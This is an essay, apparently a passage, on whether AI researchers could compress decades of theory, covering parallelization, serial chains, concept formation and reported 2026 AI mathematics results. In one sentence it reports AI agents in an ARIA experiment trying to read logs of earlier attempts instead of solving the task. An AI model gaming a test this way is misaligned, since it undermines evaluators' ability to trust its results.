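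He proposes that the pace of research depends on whichever is scarcer, the available labour or what he calls parallelization technology (the tools and methods for dividing up the work, coordinating it and combining the results). One example of this technology is software that lets a team of AI agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) work together on a project.

Trammell then considers what happens once AI has automated research and the supply of AI researchers is growing very fast. If parallelization technology improves at least as fast as the supply of researchers, the usual forecasts of explosive progress still hold. If it improves more slowly than that, but faster than technology as a whole, progress still explodes, but later. If it improves just fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate without making it accelerate indefinitely.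 Compressing thirty years of theory into one requires only a single very productive year, so it depends mostly on how good parallelization technology is when the AI researchers arrive.

Coordination may be very good once AI takes over from people. Trammell expects a large one-off improvement at that point, because a new copy can start with everything its colleagues know and needs no training. *Organizing Intelligence* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion with an economic model of firms, in which more competent workers produce more but the best team size stays the same. The best size rises when workers coordinate better, and copies of one AI can do this by handing each other their complete working state.

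So far the measurements come from small teams. In *Avalon-M1*, Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to work as an organisation, in which one copy acts as chief executive and hires up to eight others as specialists. On long tasks, mainly software, the amount of code grew as the number of specialists to the power 0.41, so eight specialists wrote about 2.3 times as much as one. The exponent was 0.66 on open-ended tasks and 0.31 on tasks with a fixed specification or a single answer. Coordination took 12 percent of working time with one specialist and 30 percent with eight.

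These exponents probably understate how well the teams did. They are based on the number of specialists, which leaves out the chief executive. Zarov and colleagues point out that output exactly proportional to the size of the whole team would therefore have given an exponent of about 0.73. Lines of code are also a crude measure. Zarov and colleagues' results on time are more useful here. Across 12 tests, the organisation scored about as well as a single agent that produced the same number of tokens, in roughly a third of the estimated time. If all nine copies were working, that speedup is equivalent to an exponent of 0.5.

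On a test of difficult mathematical proofs, the organisation with eight specialists scored 39.0 percent and a single agent scored 23.8 percent, but the organisation also did more thinking in total. Across all the tests, letting one agent think for longer recovered about four-fifths of the organisation's advantage. So most of the benefit came from the amount of thought, and dividing the work among copies mainly made it faster. This is in slight tension with the Serial Scaling Hypothesis, though tests that a model can finish in hours may not contain very long chains.

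Coordination seems to reduce duplication. In experiments that included making programs for AI chips run faster, *AReaL-RSI* (2026) compared AI researchers that shared their findings and had specialised roles with ones that explored independently. The coordinated teams' programs took between 1.9 and 27.5 percent less time to run than those of the independent researchers. Teams that shared findings but had no specialised roles did worse than teams with both. Indiscriminate sharing can make researchers settle on the same approach too early.

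Nobody knows whether any of these models holds for thousands of AI copies. OpenAI's final proof for the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, came from a group of around 10,000 agents working at once. We would need to know how far 1,000 agents would have got in the same time to tell how much the other 9,000 contributed.

Trammell proposes an experiment in which researchers give larger and larger groups of agents the same well-defined problem and a fixed period to work on it, to see at what size the extra agents mostly duplicate work or get in each other's way. Researchers could then improve the coordination software and see whether that size rises. Without a fixed period, it would be hard to tell whether the agents were crowding each other or the problem was getting harder. His suggested problem is to train NanoGPT, a small language model, more efficiently.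 METR (2026) estimates that each further 1 percent improvement in the NanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train that model as fast as possible, costs very roughly $2,500 of human labour. This gives a human baseline for cost, but doesn't show how much of the work people could have done at the same time. For theory, a long theorem that nobody has yet proved would be a closer test, since training runs take time of their own.

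### The case for fast copies

The best argument against worrying about any of this is that AI researchers would also be fast. *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, a 2025 essay, makes the argument with three imaginary AI companies. All three have the same total amount of computing to use, but they differ in their staff and in how long they have:

| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
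|---|---|---|---|
| Time to work | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Quality of staff | today's median | today's mix | the world's 100 best |

AutomatedCorp is a hypothetical company with 200,000 AI copies, each as good as the best human researchers and 50 times as fast, so they get 50 years of thinking time in a calendar year. Most people would expect SlowCorp to get far less done in its week than NormalCorp does in its year, and the essay's author guesses at least ten times less. The step from NormalCorp to AutomatedCorp is about as large as the step from SlowCorp to NormalCorp, so it should bring a similar gain. The author's best guess is a gain of about 20 times.

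Someone who expects a much smaller gain has to explain why human thinking speed is special. The essay imagines aliens who think 50 times more slowly than we do and wonder whether researchers as fast as us would make much difference. If they would be wrong to doubt it, we may also be wrong to doubt that researchers much faster than us would make a difference.

One reader thought that 1,000 research groups might produce the same 20 insights 50 times over, and that a tenfold gain was more likely than a twentyfold one. The author answered that even with a λ of 0.4, about the harshest value he had heard of, having 50 times as many workers is still worth about five times as much labour, and each worker is also 50 times faster. Another reader argued that SlowCorp looks hopeless partly because today's research methods suit companies that have a year to work. The reader said a company that had always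 worked in one-week bursts would have found better methods for doing so, and it's hard to guess how well it would perform.

For theory, which needs few experiments, the gain could be larger. With 50 times as many workers, each 50 times as fast, AutomatedCorp would get through a chain of results 50 times faster than NormalCorp, and through unrelated problems up to 2,500 times faster. With a λ of 0.4, its effective labour would be roughly 240 times NormalCorp's. All three figures exceed the 30-fold speedup needed to do thirty years of theory in one year, so serial dependence would not prevent it if AI researchers were this good and this fast.

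Forecasts that combine the number of AI copies and their speed into a single figure hide how much the time saved depends on speed. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, makes a similar point in its discussion of limitations, which is that a single total for computing power can't show that some steps won't go faster with more parallel hardware.

The factor of 50 is an assumption, and it includes a factor of three for working around the clock. An AI may also need more steps than a person to reach the same result. If it thinks 100 times as fast but takes five times as many steps, it shortens the chain only 20-fold.

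An AI agent also has to sustain its work over long periods. *FormaTheoria* (2026) reports on AI agents that translated a large body of existing group theory into Lean. The longest single run lasted 9.17 days, and the agent had to condense its working notes 606 times, about once every 22 minutes, to make room for more. At 50 times human speed, one of Soares's 25-year pieces would take half a year of unbroken work, about 20 times as long as that run, and the agent would have to find the theory rather than translate it. If an agent loses a little context each time it condenses its notes, working for that long may be harder than working that fast.

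### The depth of theories that do not exist yet

We can measure the depth of some finished mathematics. *The Network Structure of Mathlib* (Li, Peng et al., 2026) maps the main library of mathematics written in Lean. The library has 308,129 definitions, theorems and other entries, with 8.4 million dependencies, but is only 84 layers deep. That is an average of more than 3,600 entries per layer, which looks very favourable to adding AI copies.

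But the 84 layers don't show how long the work took, since one entry may be trivial and the next may have taken somebody a decade. Lean itself adds about three-quarters of the dependencies, many of them so obvious that no mathematician would mention them. A finished library also doesn't necessarily record the order of discovery. Mathematicians often prove a theorem in a clumsy way first and only later see that a short proof from basic definitions would have been enough. The library then includes the short proof and leaves out the first one, which may have been most of the work.

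The measured depth also depends on how the library is arranged into files. The same library is 153 layers deep when measured by which files draw on which others, because a typical file brings in far more than it uses. Since the choice of filing system can nearly double the depth, we should be cautious about any single figure for the depth of a subject.

One could learn more from a field's history by working out which past advances depended on others and which could have been made at the same time. Nobody can map these dependencies for a theory that doesn't exist yet, and Soares's figure of 25 years is a guess about them.

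The chain may also be avoidable. Soares's model fixes the pieces in advance, but there may be several routes to a theorem, and copies can try them all at once. The time needed then depends on the shortest route that any of them finds. Sometimes a different description of the problem removes the chain. Liu and colleagues give the example of the air in a room. To predict where every particle will be in ten seconds, a computer has to follow the collisions in order, as it does with the five balls. Physicists who want only the temperature and pressure can calculate them without following any particles, but somebody first had to think of describing the air that way.

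## New concepts in the history of theory, and whether search can find them

A better description can settle a theoretical question that search could only work through case by case, as with the air in a room. A chessboard puzzle that the philosopher Max Black published in 1946 is another example.

### Dominoes on a chessboard

Cut two diagonally opposite corners off a chessboard, and 62 squares remain. A domino covers two neighbouring squares. Can 31 dominoes cover the board?

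A program that searches blindly lays down dominoes one at a time and backs up whenever it gets stuck. Since no arrangement works, it can stop only after ruling them all out, and the number of possibilities grows exponentially with the board's area. An ordinary 8-by-8 board has 12,988,816 coverings, and for a 100-by-100 board the number has more than 1,200 digits.

Colouring the squares like a chessboard shows that the dominoes can't cover the board. Every domino covers one square of each colour, but opposite corners have the same colour, so cutting them off leaves 32 squares of one colour and 30 of the other. The same argument works for a 100-by-100 board with opposite corners removed, and for any shape that has more squares of one colour than of the other.

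The colours are the new concept, since the puzzle is the same on a blank board. A program that only searches over where to put the next domino will never introduce colours, however fast it runs. John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, set the puzzle in 1964 as a "tough nut" for theorem-proving programs. Stefan Dantchev and Søren Riis proved in 2001 that resolution, a standard method in such programs, needs a number of steps that grows exponentially with the width of the board.

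In 2019 Marijn Heule, Benjamin Kiesl and Armin Biere published another short argument, which does not use colouring and is much easier for a program to find. It lets the program discard an arrangement if moving a few dominoes would turn it into another that is just as good. A search that is hopeless with one set of reasoning steps can therefore become easy with a slightly larger set, so whether a problem needs a new concept depends partly on which steps the searcher already has.

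### Eight years for general relativity

Soares's argument about long, unbroken pieces of work assumes that rebuilding a subject's concepts takes years, and sometimes a new generation. It has often taken that long in the past. To judge whether it would take AI as long, we need to know what people were doing during that time.

Albert Einstein had the idea behind general relativity in 1907, when he realised that a person in free fall does not feel their own weight, so gravity and acceleration must be closely related. He presented the final equations in November 1915, but for much of the first four years he worked mainly on other things, especially radiation and quantum theory. In 1912 he realised that he needed the mathematics of curved space, which already existed but which he didn't know. Bernhard Riemann had laid the foundations in 1854, and Gregorio Ricci and Tullio Levi-Civita had published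 a practical way of calculating with it around 1900. Einstein's friend Marcel Grossmann pointed him to this work.

Einstein had considered equations very close to the right ones by early 1913, as the historian John Norton showed in 1984 from a notebook Einstein kept in Zurich. Einstein rejected them, partly because he thought they disagreed with Newton's law where gravity is weak. He and Grossmann published a different theory, which Einstein defended for more than two years before giving it up.

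An AI would not have had to spend time working at the patent office, and it would have known Ricci's mathematics from the start. It might well have made Einstein's mistake. If the mistake delayed him by two and a half years of thinking, it would delay an AI working at 50 times human speed by about 18 days.

How someone comes up with a new idea in the first place is harder to explain. Zahavy (2026), in *LLMs can't jump*, argues that today's AI is good at finding patterns in data and increasingly good at deduction, but has no mechanism for producing new explanatory hypotheses. The paper's main example is general relativity, because Einstein had very little data to extract it from. He did have some, since physicists had known since Galileo that all bodies fall at the same rate, and since 1859 that Mercury's orbit drifts slightly more than Newton's theory predicts. Einstein relied heavily on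 the first fact to develop his theory and used the second to check it. If so little data and a lot of thought were enough, an AI would not have needed to wait for a new experiment to find the theory.

Special relativity fits Soares's picture better. In 1887 Albert Michelson and Edward Morley looked for signs that the Earth moves through the ether, the medium that was supposed to carry light, and found none. Asimov Press' *Designing AI for Disruptive Science* recounts that many physicists continued to believe in the ether anyway. Hendrik Lorentz proposed that objects shrink as they move through it, by just enough to hide the Earth's motion. Einstein published his alternative, special relativity, in 1905, when he was 26.

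Physics may not have needed a new generation to find new concepts. Einstein was young in 1905, but he was 36 when he overturned his own false theory of gravity. In biology, David Hull and colleagues found in 1978 that age explained less than a tenth of the differences in how quickly British scientists accepted evolution after Darwin published it. Waiting for a new generation also delays the spread of an idea more than its discovery.

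### Grothendieck and Turing

Missing mathematics accounted for much more of the time in algebraic geometry, which studies the shapes that polynomial equations define. In 1949 André Weil made several conjectures about how many solutions such equations have in finite number systems. He saw that they would follow from a suitable version of cohomology, a method topologists use to study the holes in a shape, but no such version existed.

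In the late 1950s, Alexander Grothendieck set out to rebuild algebraic geometry so that it could support the cohomology theory needed to prove Weil's conjectures. His central concept was the scheme, a kind of geometric space defined so broadly that even the whole numbers form one. He and his collaborators had the theory by the mid-1960s, and in 1973 his former student Pierre Deligne proved the last and hardest of the conjectures. Grothendieck compared his way of working to soaking a nut until the shell opens by itself, where others would use a hammer and chisel.

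Of these cases, those 24 years best support Soares. The theory needed many definitions, and the later ones relied on the earlier ones. Grothendieck's treatise with Jean Dieudonné, written between 1960 and 1967, fills about 1,800 pages and covers only four of the thirteen chapters they planned. An AI could think and write faster, but it would still have to build the theory roughly from the bottom up.

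Even here, some steps in the chain were avoidable. Bernard Dwork proved the first of Weil's conjectures in 1960 without the new cohomology. Grothendieck meant to derive the last one from further conjectures of his own, but Deligne proved it without them. The theory was also meant for much more than Weil's conjectures, so not all the time spent on it was needed to prove them.

Alan Turing needed only about a year to define computation. In 1928 David Hilbert and Wilhelm Ackermann had asked for a mechanical procedure that would decide whether any statement of formal logic is valid. To prove that no such procedure exists, someone had to define exactly what a mechanical procedure is. Turing learned of the problem from Max Newman's lectures at Cambridge in 1935 and submitted his answer in May 1936. According to *Assessing LLMs' mathematical abilities requires understanding the various mechanisms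 of mathematical creativity* (Gangloff, 2026), the decisive step was to notice that a clerk following a rulebook could be an object of mathematics, and the rest of Turing's paper depends on this.

Alonzo Church published an equivalent definition a few months before Turing, and Emil Post described a very similar machine in the same year. These independent discoveries suggest that many copies of an AI could have found the concept too. But all three men wrote soon after Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorems of 1931, which had shown how to treat proofs as mathematical objects. The concept may have been easy to find only after that, and extra searchers in 1900 might not have found it.

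Persuading people took surprisingly little of the time in these cases, but it could take longer in others. Évariste Galois, who died in 1832, used what we now call group theory to explain which equations can be solved by taking roots. His explanation did not appear in print until 1846. An AI that can use its own concepts immediately doesn't have to wait for them to be published.

Sometimes the concept a field needs already exists in another field. In the 1950s mathematicians could not tell when two Bernoulli shifts, a kind of random process, were essentially the same. Gangloff describes how Andrei Kolmogorov and Yakov Sinai solved part of this problem in 1958–59 by adapting entropy, which physicists had used since the nineteenth century, and showing that shifts with different entropies can't be the same. Donald Ornstein did not prove the converse, that shifts with equal entropies are the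 same, until 1970. An AI that had read both literatures might have made the connection to entropy decades earlier, but someone would still have had to prove the converse.

### What famous cases leave out

These cases are a poor sample because people remember them for having concepts that were important and hard to find. Mathematicians routinely introduce definitions to get through a proof, often in an afternoon. If most theoretical progress comes from such small definitions, the famous cases make the need for new concepts look like a bigger obstacle than it is.

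The sample is also biased in the other direction, because it includes only searches that succeeded. It leaves out any concept that would have settled a question in 1950 but that nobody has thought of yet. The starting dates are also chosen with hindsight. Counting from Einstein's idea in 1907 gives eight years for general relativity, but counting from the discovery of Mercury's drift gives 56. According to an Indian Institute of Science account of a talk by the mathematician Kevin Buzzard, Fermat's Last Theorem needs only school arithmetic to state, but the 1994 proof uses elliptic curves, modular forms and much else. Fermat wrote the theorem down around 1637, but hardly anyone could have been working on that proof for most of the time since.

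To estimate a compression factor, it would be more useful to know how many hours people spent thinking about each concept, and how many of those hours had to come one after another. No such record exists, but Einstein's thinking time was clearly well under eight years, and Turing's was at most a year.

### Searching for definitions

Finding a concept may be a kind of search. A definition is a piece of text, so a program can generate candidates and score them by how much they shorten proofs. A definition that takes d lines to state and saves s lines in each of n proofs is worth having if n × s is greater than d. The colouring of a chessboard takes a line or two to state and saves millions of lines, so it would score extremely well.

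In 2021, Kevin Ellis and colleagues built DreamCoder, a program that solves puzzles by writing short programs. It looks for pieces of code that recur in its solutions, and turns a piece into a new command if this makes the solutions and the command's definition shorter in total. The new commands then help it solve harder puzzles. When its creators gave it formulas from physics textbooks and only very general operations on lists, it built up the basic operations on vectors and used them to express the formulas.

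Gangloff takes this view seriously, since mathematicians may themselves propose a definition and see afterwards whether it was fruitful, and some AI systems already search in much the same way. But Gangloff thinks this covers only half of the problem. Systems such as FunSearch and AlphaEvolve, which generate and score mathematical constructions, look for objects of a kind already specified in the problem. Turing had to see that a clerk's work could be defined mathematically at all, and he had no list of possible definitions of computation to score. Gangloff suggests that if today's systems only recombine what they have, steps like this are out of their reach in principle, but admits that this premise is unproved.

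The claim that search cannot find new concepts even in principle is hard to defend for a system that writes freely in Lean or in English. Lean's library already has definitions of Turing machines and schemes, both fairly short, and a program that tried every possible text would eventually write them. This would take far too long, since there are 10^400 texts of 200 characters in an alphabet of 100 symbols, so the system needs some way to choose which texts to try. The dispute is therefore about efficiency, which can improve. Language models' training data also contains far more about what clerks, chess players and mathematicians do than Turing had read, as Gangloff acknowledges.

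New definitions are easy to produce, so scoring them is the more serious difficulty. *Mapping Mathematical Hardness* (2026) describes an AI agent that was asked for an inequality relating the number of primes to the number of twin primes (pairs such as 11 and 13) and defined a function that did not appear in the literature. Judging whether such a function is worth keeping requires knowing which proofs it should shorten, because a program can generate any number of dull theorems, and some definition will shorten their proofs too.

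Douglas Lenat's 1976 program AM searched for new mathematical concepts. It started with about a hundred simple ones, such as sets and lists, altered them to make new ones, and pursued those that scored well on about 250 rules for what is interesting. It arrived at prime numbers, among other concepts, but after a while it found little more of interest. Lenat had written the rules himself, and he concluded that AM needed new rules to judge the new concepts it was forming.

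An AI could instead rely on people's judgment. Mathematicians have published thousands of open problems, and a definition that helps solve several famous ones is probably good. This might work well for the first few years' worth of progress, but an AI doing thirty years of theory in one will soon be working on questions nobody has asked yet, and it will have to decide which of them matter. Even with existing problems, the score may come late. Someone counting lines in 1961 would have seen several hundred pages of Grothendieck's definitions and no proof of Weil's conjectures to offset them. *Grant Sanderson*, Patel's interview with the maker of the mathematics channel 3Blue1Brown, has a section heading to the effect that checking a conceptual breakthrough "can be a century long" process.

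Fast provers should shorten that wait, because they can try thousands of problems overnight, with and without the new definition. They help less with the purposes those problems serve. In an October 2026 lecture that The Indian Express reported, Terence Tao said that solving problems is only a means to broader ends, and that optimising blindly for it now harms mathematics. *From Solvers to Research*, a 2026 survey by Jiang, Liang and colleagues, still lists generating conjectures and concepts among its five priorities for future work.

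### Sarnak's AlphaZero Test

The number theorist Peter Sarnak proposed a test of whether a machine can do without human concepts. A theorem prover would get only the Ramanujan conjecture in its original form, with no outside data or theory, and would have to decide whether the conjecture is true. The test is named after AlphaZero, a program that learned chess from the rules alone by playing against itself. Sarnak proposed it in a lecture in January 2025 and again in August 2026, and Gamburd (2026) describes it in *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan*.

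The 1916 conjecture is easy to state. It concerns the infinite product x(1 − x)^24(1 − x²)^24(1 − x³)^24 and so on. When this is expanded in powers of x, the coefficient of x^p lies between −2p^(11/2) and 2p^(11/2) for every prime p. When p is 2, for example, the coefficient is −24 and the limits are about ±90.5. For a long time the only known proof was Deligne's, which derives the conjecture from Weil's conjectures and so depends on Grothendieck's theory. A prover that starts from nothing has to recreate some 58 years of mathematics or find a proof that doesn't need it.

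Sarnak expects it to fail on most theorems whose current proofs rely on large bodies of theory. He expects AI instead to extend existing theories, much as the chess program Stockfish extends what people know about chess. If he is wrong, he says, mathematicians would know that important statements are true without understanding why, and would have to rethink what mathematics is.

That last step assumes that the machine's proof would be unintelligible. A prover could pass by producing an enormous elementary argument or by inventing a theory, possibly a simpler one than Grothendieck's. Only inventing a theory would be concept formation. One could tell the two apart by removing the definitions the prover introduced and seeing how much longer the proof became. Timothy Gowers has a less mechanical standard, which Gamburd also reports. He says the methods should be new and surprising, yet seem natural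 in hindsight.

An AI that failed this test because it needed Grothendieck's theory to prove the Ramanujan conjecture might still be able to invent the theory that comes after it. Human mathematicians have never started from nothing either. No one has reported running the test. Gamburd points out that OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof doesn't count, because the system could draw on everything mathematicians had published.

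### Hassabis's 1911 test

Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, proposes training an AI only on what people knew in 1911 and seeing whether it can arrive at general relativity.

This is closer to what AI would have to do to compress theory, since it begins where human researchers began. But the choice of year matters a lot. By the end of 1911, Einstein had published both his idea about free fall and a prediction that gravity bends light, and Ricci's mathematics was also in print. An AI that passed would have connected a known idea to known mathematics and got past Einstein's false start. That would be remarkable, but the AI would not have had the original idea, and testing for that would require its knowledge to end in 1906.

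A failure would be hard to interpret because the world had produced far less text by 1911 than today's models train on, and a model trained on so little might simply be weak. A small experiment described on the website AI Productivity has this problem. Its creator trained a model on text from before 1900 and gave it experimental results that had led to quantum theory and relativity. The model's output sometimes included the claim that light comes in definite quantities of energy, roughly what Planck and Einstein concluded, but showed no real understanding of why. Nobody has reported a full-scale attempt.

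A pass could also be misleading if later knowledge leaked in through a misdated book, a modern footnote, or questions that only someone who knew the answer would ask. AI systems will exploit such leaks. ARIA (2026), a British research funding agency, had AI agents work out the rules of hidden simulated worlds, and in early runs some tried to read the logs of previous attempts instead.

A third proposal avoids leaks by asking for something nobody knows yet. To pass the Birch Test, an AI must produce, without human help, a conjecture that is clear enough to state and substantial enough to keep serious mathematicians busy. *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026) reports that no major conjecture has passed so far. One conjecture that people raised with the help of AI meets the last condition, since number theorists are still working on it. In The Indian Express' *These mathematicians are putting AI to the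 test* (2026), the Fields medallist Martin Hairer said he had seen no plausible example of a language model coming up with a genuinely new concept, but that was in February 2026, before the year's largest results.

None of these tests sets a time limit, but measuring compression requires knowing how long the AI took. Hassabis's version would be easy to time. Physicists needed four years to get from what they knew in 1911 to general relativity, so an AI that did it in six weeks would have compressed the work by a factor of about 35, at least for that one theory.

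## The mathematics AI produced in 2026: pace, order and novelty

Nobody has measured how fast an AI can do the physics of 1911, but we have dates for most of the mathematics that AI produced in 2026. Between May and November, AI systems settled several hundred open problems. For the most famous of them, the Riemann hypothesis, there is also a rough record of which step led to which.

### From May to November

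On 20 May OpenAI announced that one of its unreleased models had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture. In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart, and conjectured that the number grows barely faster than n. The model found arrangements where the number grows faster than that. The newsletter Understanding AI called this the first time a language model had resolved a somewhat famous problem. According to OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, at least five papers had built on the result by August. In one of them, Thomas Bloom and three colleagues disproved another old conjecture, about sums and products of real numbers.

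In July, Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, used Claude Fable 5 to find a counterexample to the 1939 Jacobian conjecture (CzechCrunch, *Geniální matematik to udělal znovu*).

OpenAI's August paper solved or substantially advanced ten more problems. An internal version of Astra, the company's next major model, produced the mathematical arguments and later translated them into Lean. People wrote the manuscripts with its help. The tokens needed to find all ten solutions would have cost about $2,000 at OpenAI's prices.

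Anthropic's August result came from asking an unreleased version of Claude to take "a real stab" at the Riemann hypothesis. Bernhard Riemann conjectured in 1859 that all the zeros of his zeta function, apart from some trivial ones, have a real part of exactly 1/2, which puts them on a vertical line in the complex plane. These zeros determine how evenly the primes lie along the number line. Mathematicians had already shown that at least 41.6 percent of the zeros lie on the vertical line. Claude didn't prove the hypothesis, but Anthropic reported that it raised that figure to 67.2 percent. Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* reports that Claude tried 650 ideas that failed and used 60 sub-agents, which are copies that each take on part of the job. One sub-agent reached an intermediate figure of one-half in 3 hours and 34 minutes, by a route that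 its instructions had not suggested. The person who set the problem mostly offered encouragement.

On 8 September OpenAI published a proof that the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow can break down, producing infinite speeds, when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. About 10,000 agents found the proof in 88 hours, or about a century of agent time. Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University posted papers on similar breakdowns the same day, and the two sides have quarrelled over the work since.

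The largest batch of solutions came on 6 October. OpenAI had given a single model about 4,000 problems, mostly with one prompt each, and instructed it to produce a full solution even if the problem was open. The solutions took an average of three hours of computing, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter, thezvi. By one ranking, they covered 90 of the 500 most important open problems in mathematics.

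Reports of this release give different sizes because they count different things. OpenAI published 722 manuscripts and grouped them into 372 families, so "372 problems" is a count of families. It then withdrew three, leaving 719 manuscripts. Understanding AI reports 706 and doesn't explain the difference.

On 20 November, ten weeks after OpenAI's result, Alpöge and Buckmaster announced that the Navier–Stokes equations can break down without any outside force. The same day, Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, and two independent groups confirmed it a day later.

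### Six weeks on the Riemann hypothesis

OpenAI's October release had included a weaker statement, the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, that no zero has a real part greater than 7/8. Until then, mathematicians could exclude zeros only from a region that narrows higher up the plane. The position of the zeros limits how far the count of primes can differ from its expected value. For the primes up to 10^16, a limit of 7/8 allows an error of very roughly 10^14, while the full hypothesis allows only about 10^8.

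By Alpöge's account, the full proof began with a lesser result released alongside the quasi-Riemann proof. This lesser result excluded Siegel zeros (hypothetical zeros very close to 1), which the quasi-Riemann proof had already ruled out. But Alpöge recognised the lesser result's method as a weak form of one that Sergei Stepanov had used in 1969 to prove a counterpart of the Riemann hypothesis for curves over finite number systems.

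Stepanov's method bounds the number of solutions to an equation by building a nonzero polynomial that has a repeated zero at every solution. A nonzero polynomial of degree 100 has at most 100 zeros, counting a tenfold zero ten times. If it has a tenfold zero at every solution, the equation has at most 10 solutions. For a given degree, zeros that repeat more times give a tighter bound.

Mathematicians detect a function's repeated zeros by differentiating it, but they can't differentiate a whole number. The new proof seems to use divisibility instead. Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %* describes one of the proof's central ideas as building objects that are highly divisible but can't be large. For example, a whole number divisible by 2^20 is either zero or more than a million in size.

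The proof gets enough of this effect by using theta lifts, which turn a highly symmetric function of one kind into a function of another kind. Each lift in a chain acts as one more repetition of a zero. For a sum over the primes up to X, the chain has about √X lifts, or about a thousand for primes up to a million.

Alpöge published a rough timeline that Claude had compiled afterwards. It runs from 6 October to 16 November, and some of the steps overlap.

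| Date | Step | What it drew on |
|---|---|---|
| 6 October | Alpöge sees OpenAI's argument about Siegel zeros as Stepanov's method without repeated zeros | OpenAI's release and Stepanov's 1969 proof |
| 9 October | A theta function on certain elliptic curves gives numbers divisible by high powers of a prime | Existing theory of these curves |
| From 19 October | A very simple argument for theorems of Weil and Deligne, in an easier setting than the whole numbers | An attempt to simplify an average over a family of functions |
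| 20 October | Alpöge and Claude settle on a sum over the primes themselves | A classical formula that connects primes and zeros |
| After 19 October | They find a counterpart of a double zero, then of higher ones by adding theta lifts | The determinant in OpenAI's argument and the analogy with the easier setting |
| 16 November | The generalised Riemann hypothesis, for a wider family of functions | The chains of lifts and much existing number theory |

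Alpöge decided which two ideas from the easier setting to combine and steered the work towards a similar situation in the whole numbers. Claude did most of the technical work there, in a part of the theory of automorphic forms (the highly symmetric functions that theta lifts act on) that Alpöge says he has not mastered.

Accounts differ on who had the central idea. Maier (2026), in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that Alpöge credits Claude with the idea of using a chain of theta lifts. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* attributes the chain to Alpöge and says Claude worked out how long it had to be. Alpöge's own wording is closer to the second account, since he writes that the easier setting "led us" to try chains and credits Claude by name with the length.

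He also warns that his description of Claude's parts paraphrases a machine-written summary and "might make zero sense", so this division of labour is provisional. Steven Strogatz, a mathematician at Cornell, called the pair "a very skilled AI jockey riding a very fast AI horse" (quoted in The Algorithmic Bridge's *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*). *Initial Thoughts on RH*, a number theorist's blog post (Persiflage, 2026), leaves open how much of Alpöge's success comes from skill and how much from better models and more computing power. The announcement didn't name the version of Claude.

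Parts of the finished proof could have been worked out in a different order. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) divides it into 14 components. Some produce a bound on a sum over primes, and others show that such a bound leaves no room for zeros off the line. A computer has checked this second part separately, with the bound as an assumption, so someone could have worked it out before anyone had proved the bound. Mathematicians often work this way, and thousands of published results assume the Riemann hypothesis.

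The search for the bound was more sequential. Alpöge and Claude had little reason to try a counterpart of a thousandfold zero until they had found one for a double zero. The first step had to wait for OpenAI to publish a redundant theorem about Siegel zeros, which nobody at the time would have picked out as the result that mattered.

### How long each link took

The dated steps in the Riemann timeline are 3, 10, 1 and 27 days apart, 41 days in all. Other results followed one another about as quickly. The first refinement of OpenAI's quasi-Riemann result was out by 8 October, two days after the release. *Improved zero-free half-planes for the quasi-Riemann hypothesis* (2026) followed on 12 October, and *Amplified moments and a refinement of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis* (2026) a few days after that. An extension to other number systems was out by the end of the month. The company Axiom Math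 announced an extension of the full proof nine days after Alpöge released it.

A field could produce a new result every month and still advance very little. *Simple zeros of the Riemann zeta-function* (2026) cites two follow-ups to Claude's August result on the share of zeros that lie on the critical line. One, in September, was a new proof that the share is over two-thirds. The other, in October, raised the proven minimum from 67.2 percent to 67.35 percent.

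If every important link took 41 days, a year would have room for about nine in sequence. That would be enough if the longest chain in thirty years of theory had five links, but a chain of a hundred would take about 11 years. The 2026 results don't show which is more typical, because no chain among them has more than a handful of links, and all the results started from a great deal of human theory.

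The quasi-Riemann proof, for example, uses a paper by Dunn and Radziwiłł that the *Annals of Mathematics* published in 2024, and a large sieve inequality (a bound that holds for many sums at once) that Goldmakher and Louvel published in 2013. The tools in the full proof include Galois representations and Iwasawa theory, each of which took people decades to develop. Andrew Sutherland of MIT, who helped verify the proof, also said that it builds on many mathematicians' work (Eisenstadt and Metz, *Anthropic researcher claims AI helped solve 150-year-old Riemann hypothesis*). So far, AI has added results to lines of work that people developed. It may be just as fast at producing the next twenty results by building on its own, but nobody has seen it do so.

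A person was also involved throughout the Riemann chain. Alpöge mentions all-nighters and the physical toll, and he had been preparing since his student days. An AI that chose the direction itself might have needed much less than 41 days, but without someone like Alpöge it might also have pursued unproductive directions, as it presumably did in many unreported attempts.

### Counterexamples, combinations and a possible new idea

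Many of the 2026 results didn't obviously need a new concept. The counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture is a particular set of polynomials that anyone with a computer can check. Of OpenAI's ten August results, one disproves a conjecture of Alain Connes and another constructs a non-sofic group, which nobody had been sure existed. A third gives a lower bound on Ramsey numbers, which means showing that a network can be coloured in a certain way. In each case the problem already specified what sort of object to look for. Finding it can still take a new idea, and the papers that followed the unit distance result suggest that its method, at least, was useful elsewhere.

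The quasi-Riemann proof is a better test, since it had to establish something about infinitely many zeros. *What the Machine Invented* (2026), a survey of the tools in OpenAI's October release, rates the proof "combination, leaning new", an initial assessment that specialists may revise. Nearly all the parts already existed, including the theta functions and the large sieves. The proof places a sum that is hard to control in a family of sums involving sixth powers. A symmetry of the theta function then turns the problem into one about squares, for which Goldmakher and Louvel's stronger inequality is available.

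Jonathan Keating, a mathematician at Oxford, told Hindustan Times that the quasi-Riemann proof uses many things people had "toyed with" but had perhaps lacked the courage, foresight or mental capacity to put together. This is search in the sense of combining known ideas, and it produced a theorem he had never expected to see in his lifetime. He found the full proof "several orders of magnitude more shocking", and at first glance he thought it used "completely different ingredients".

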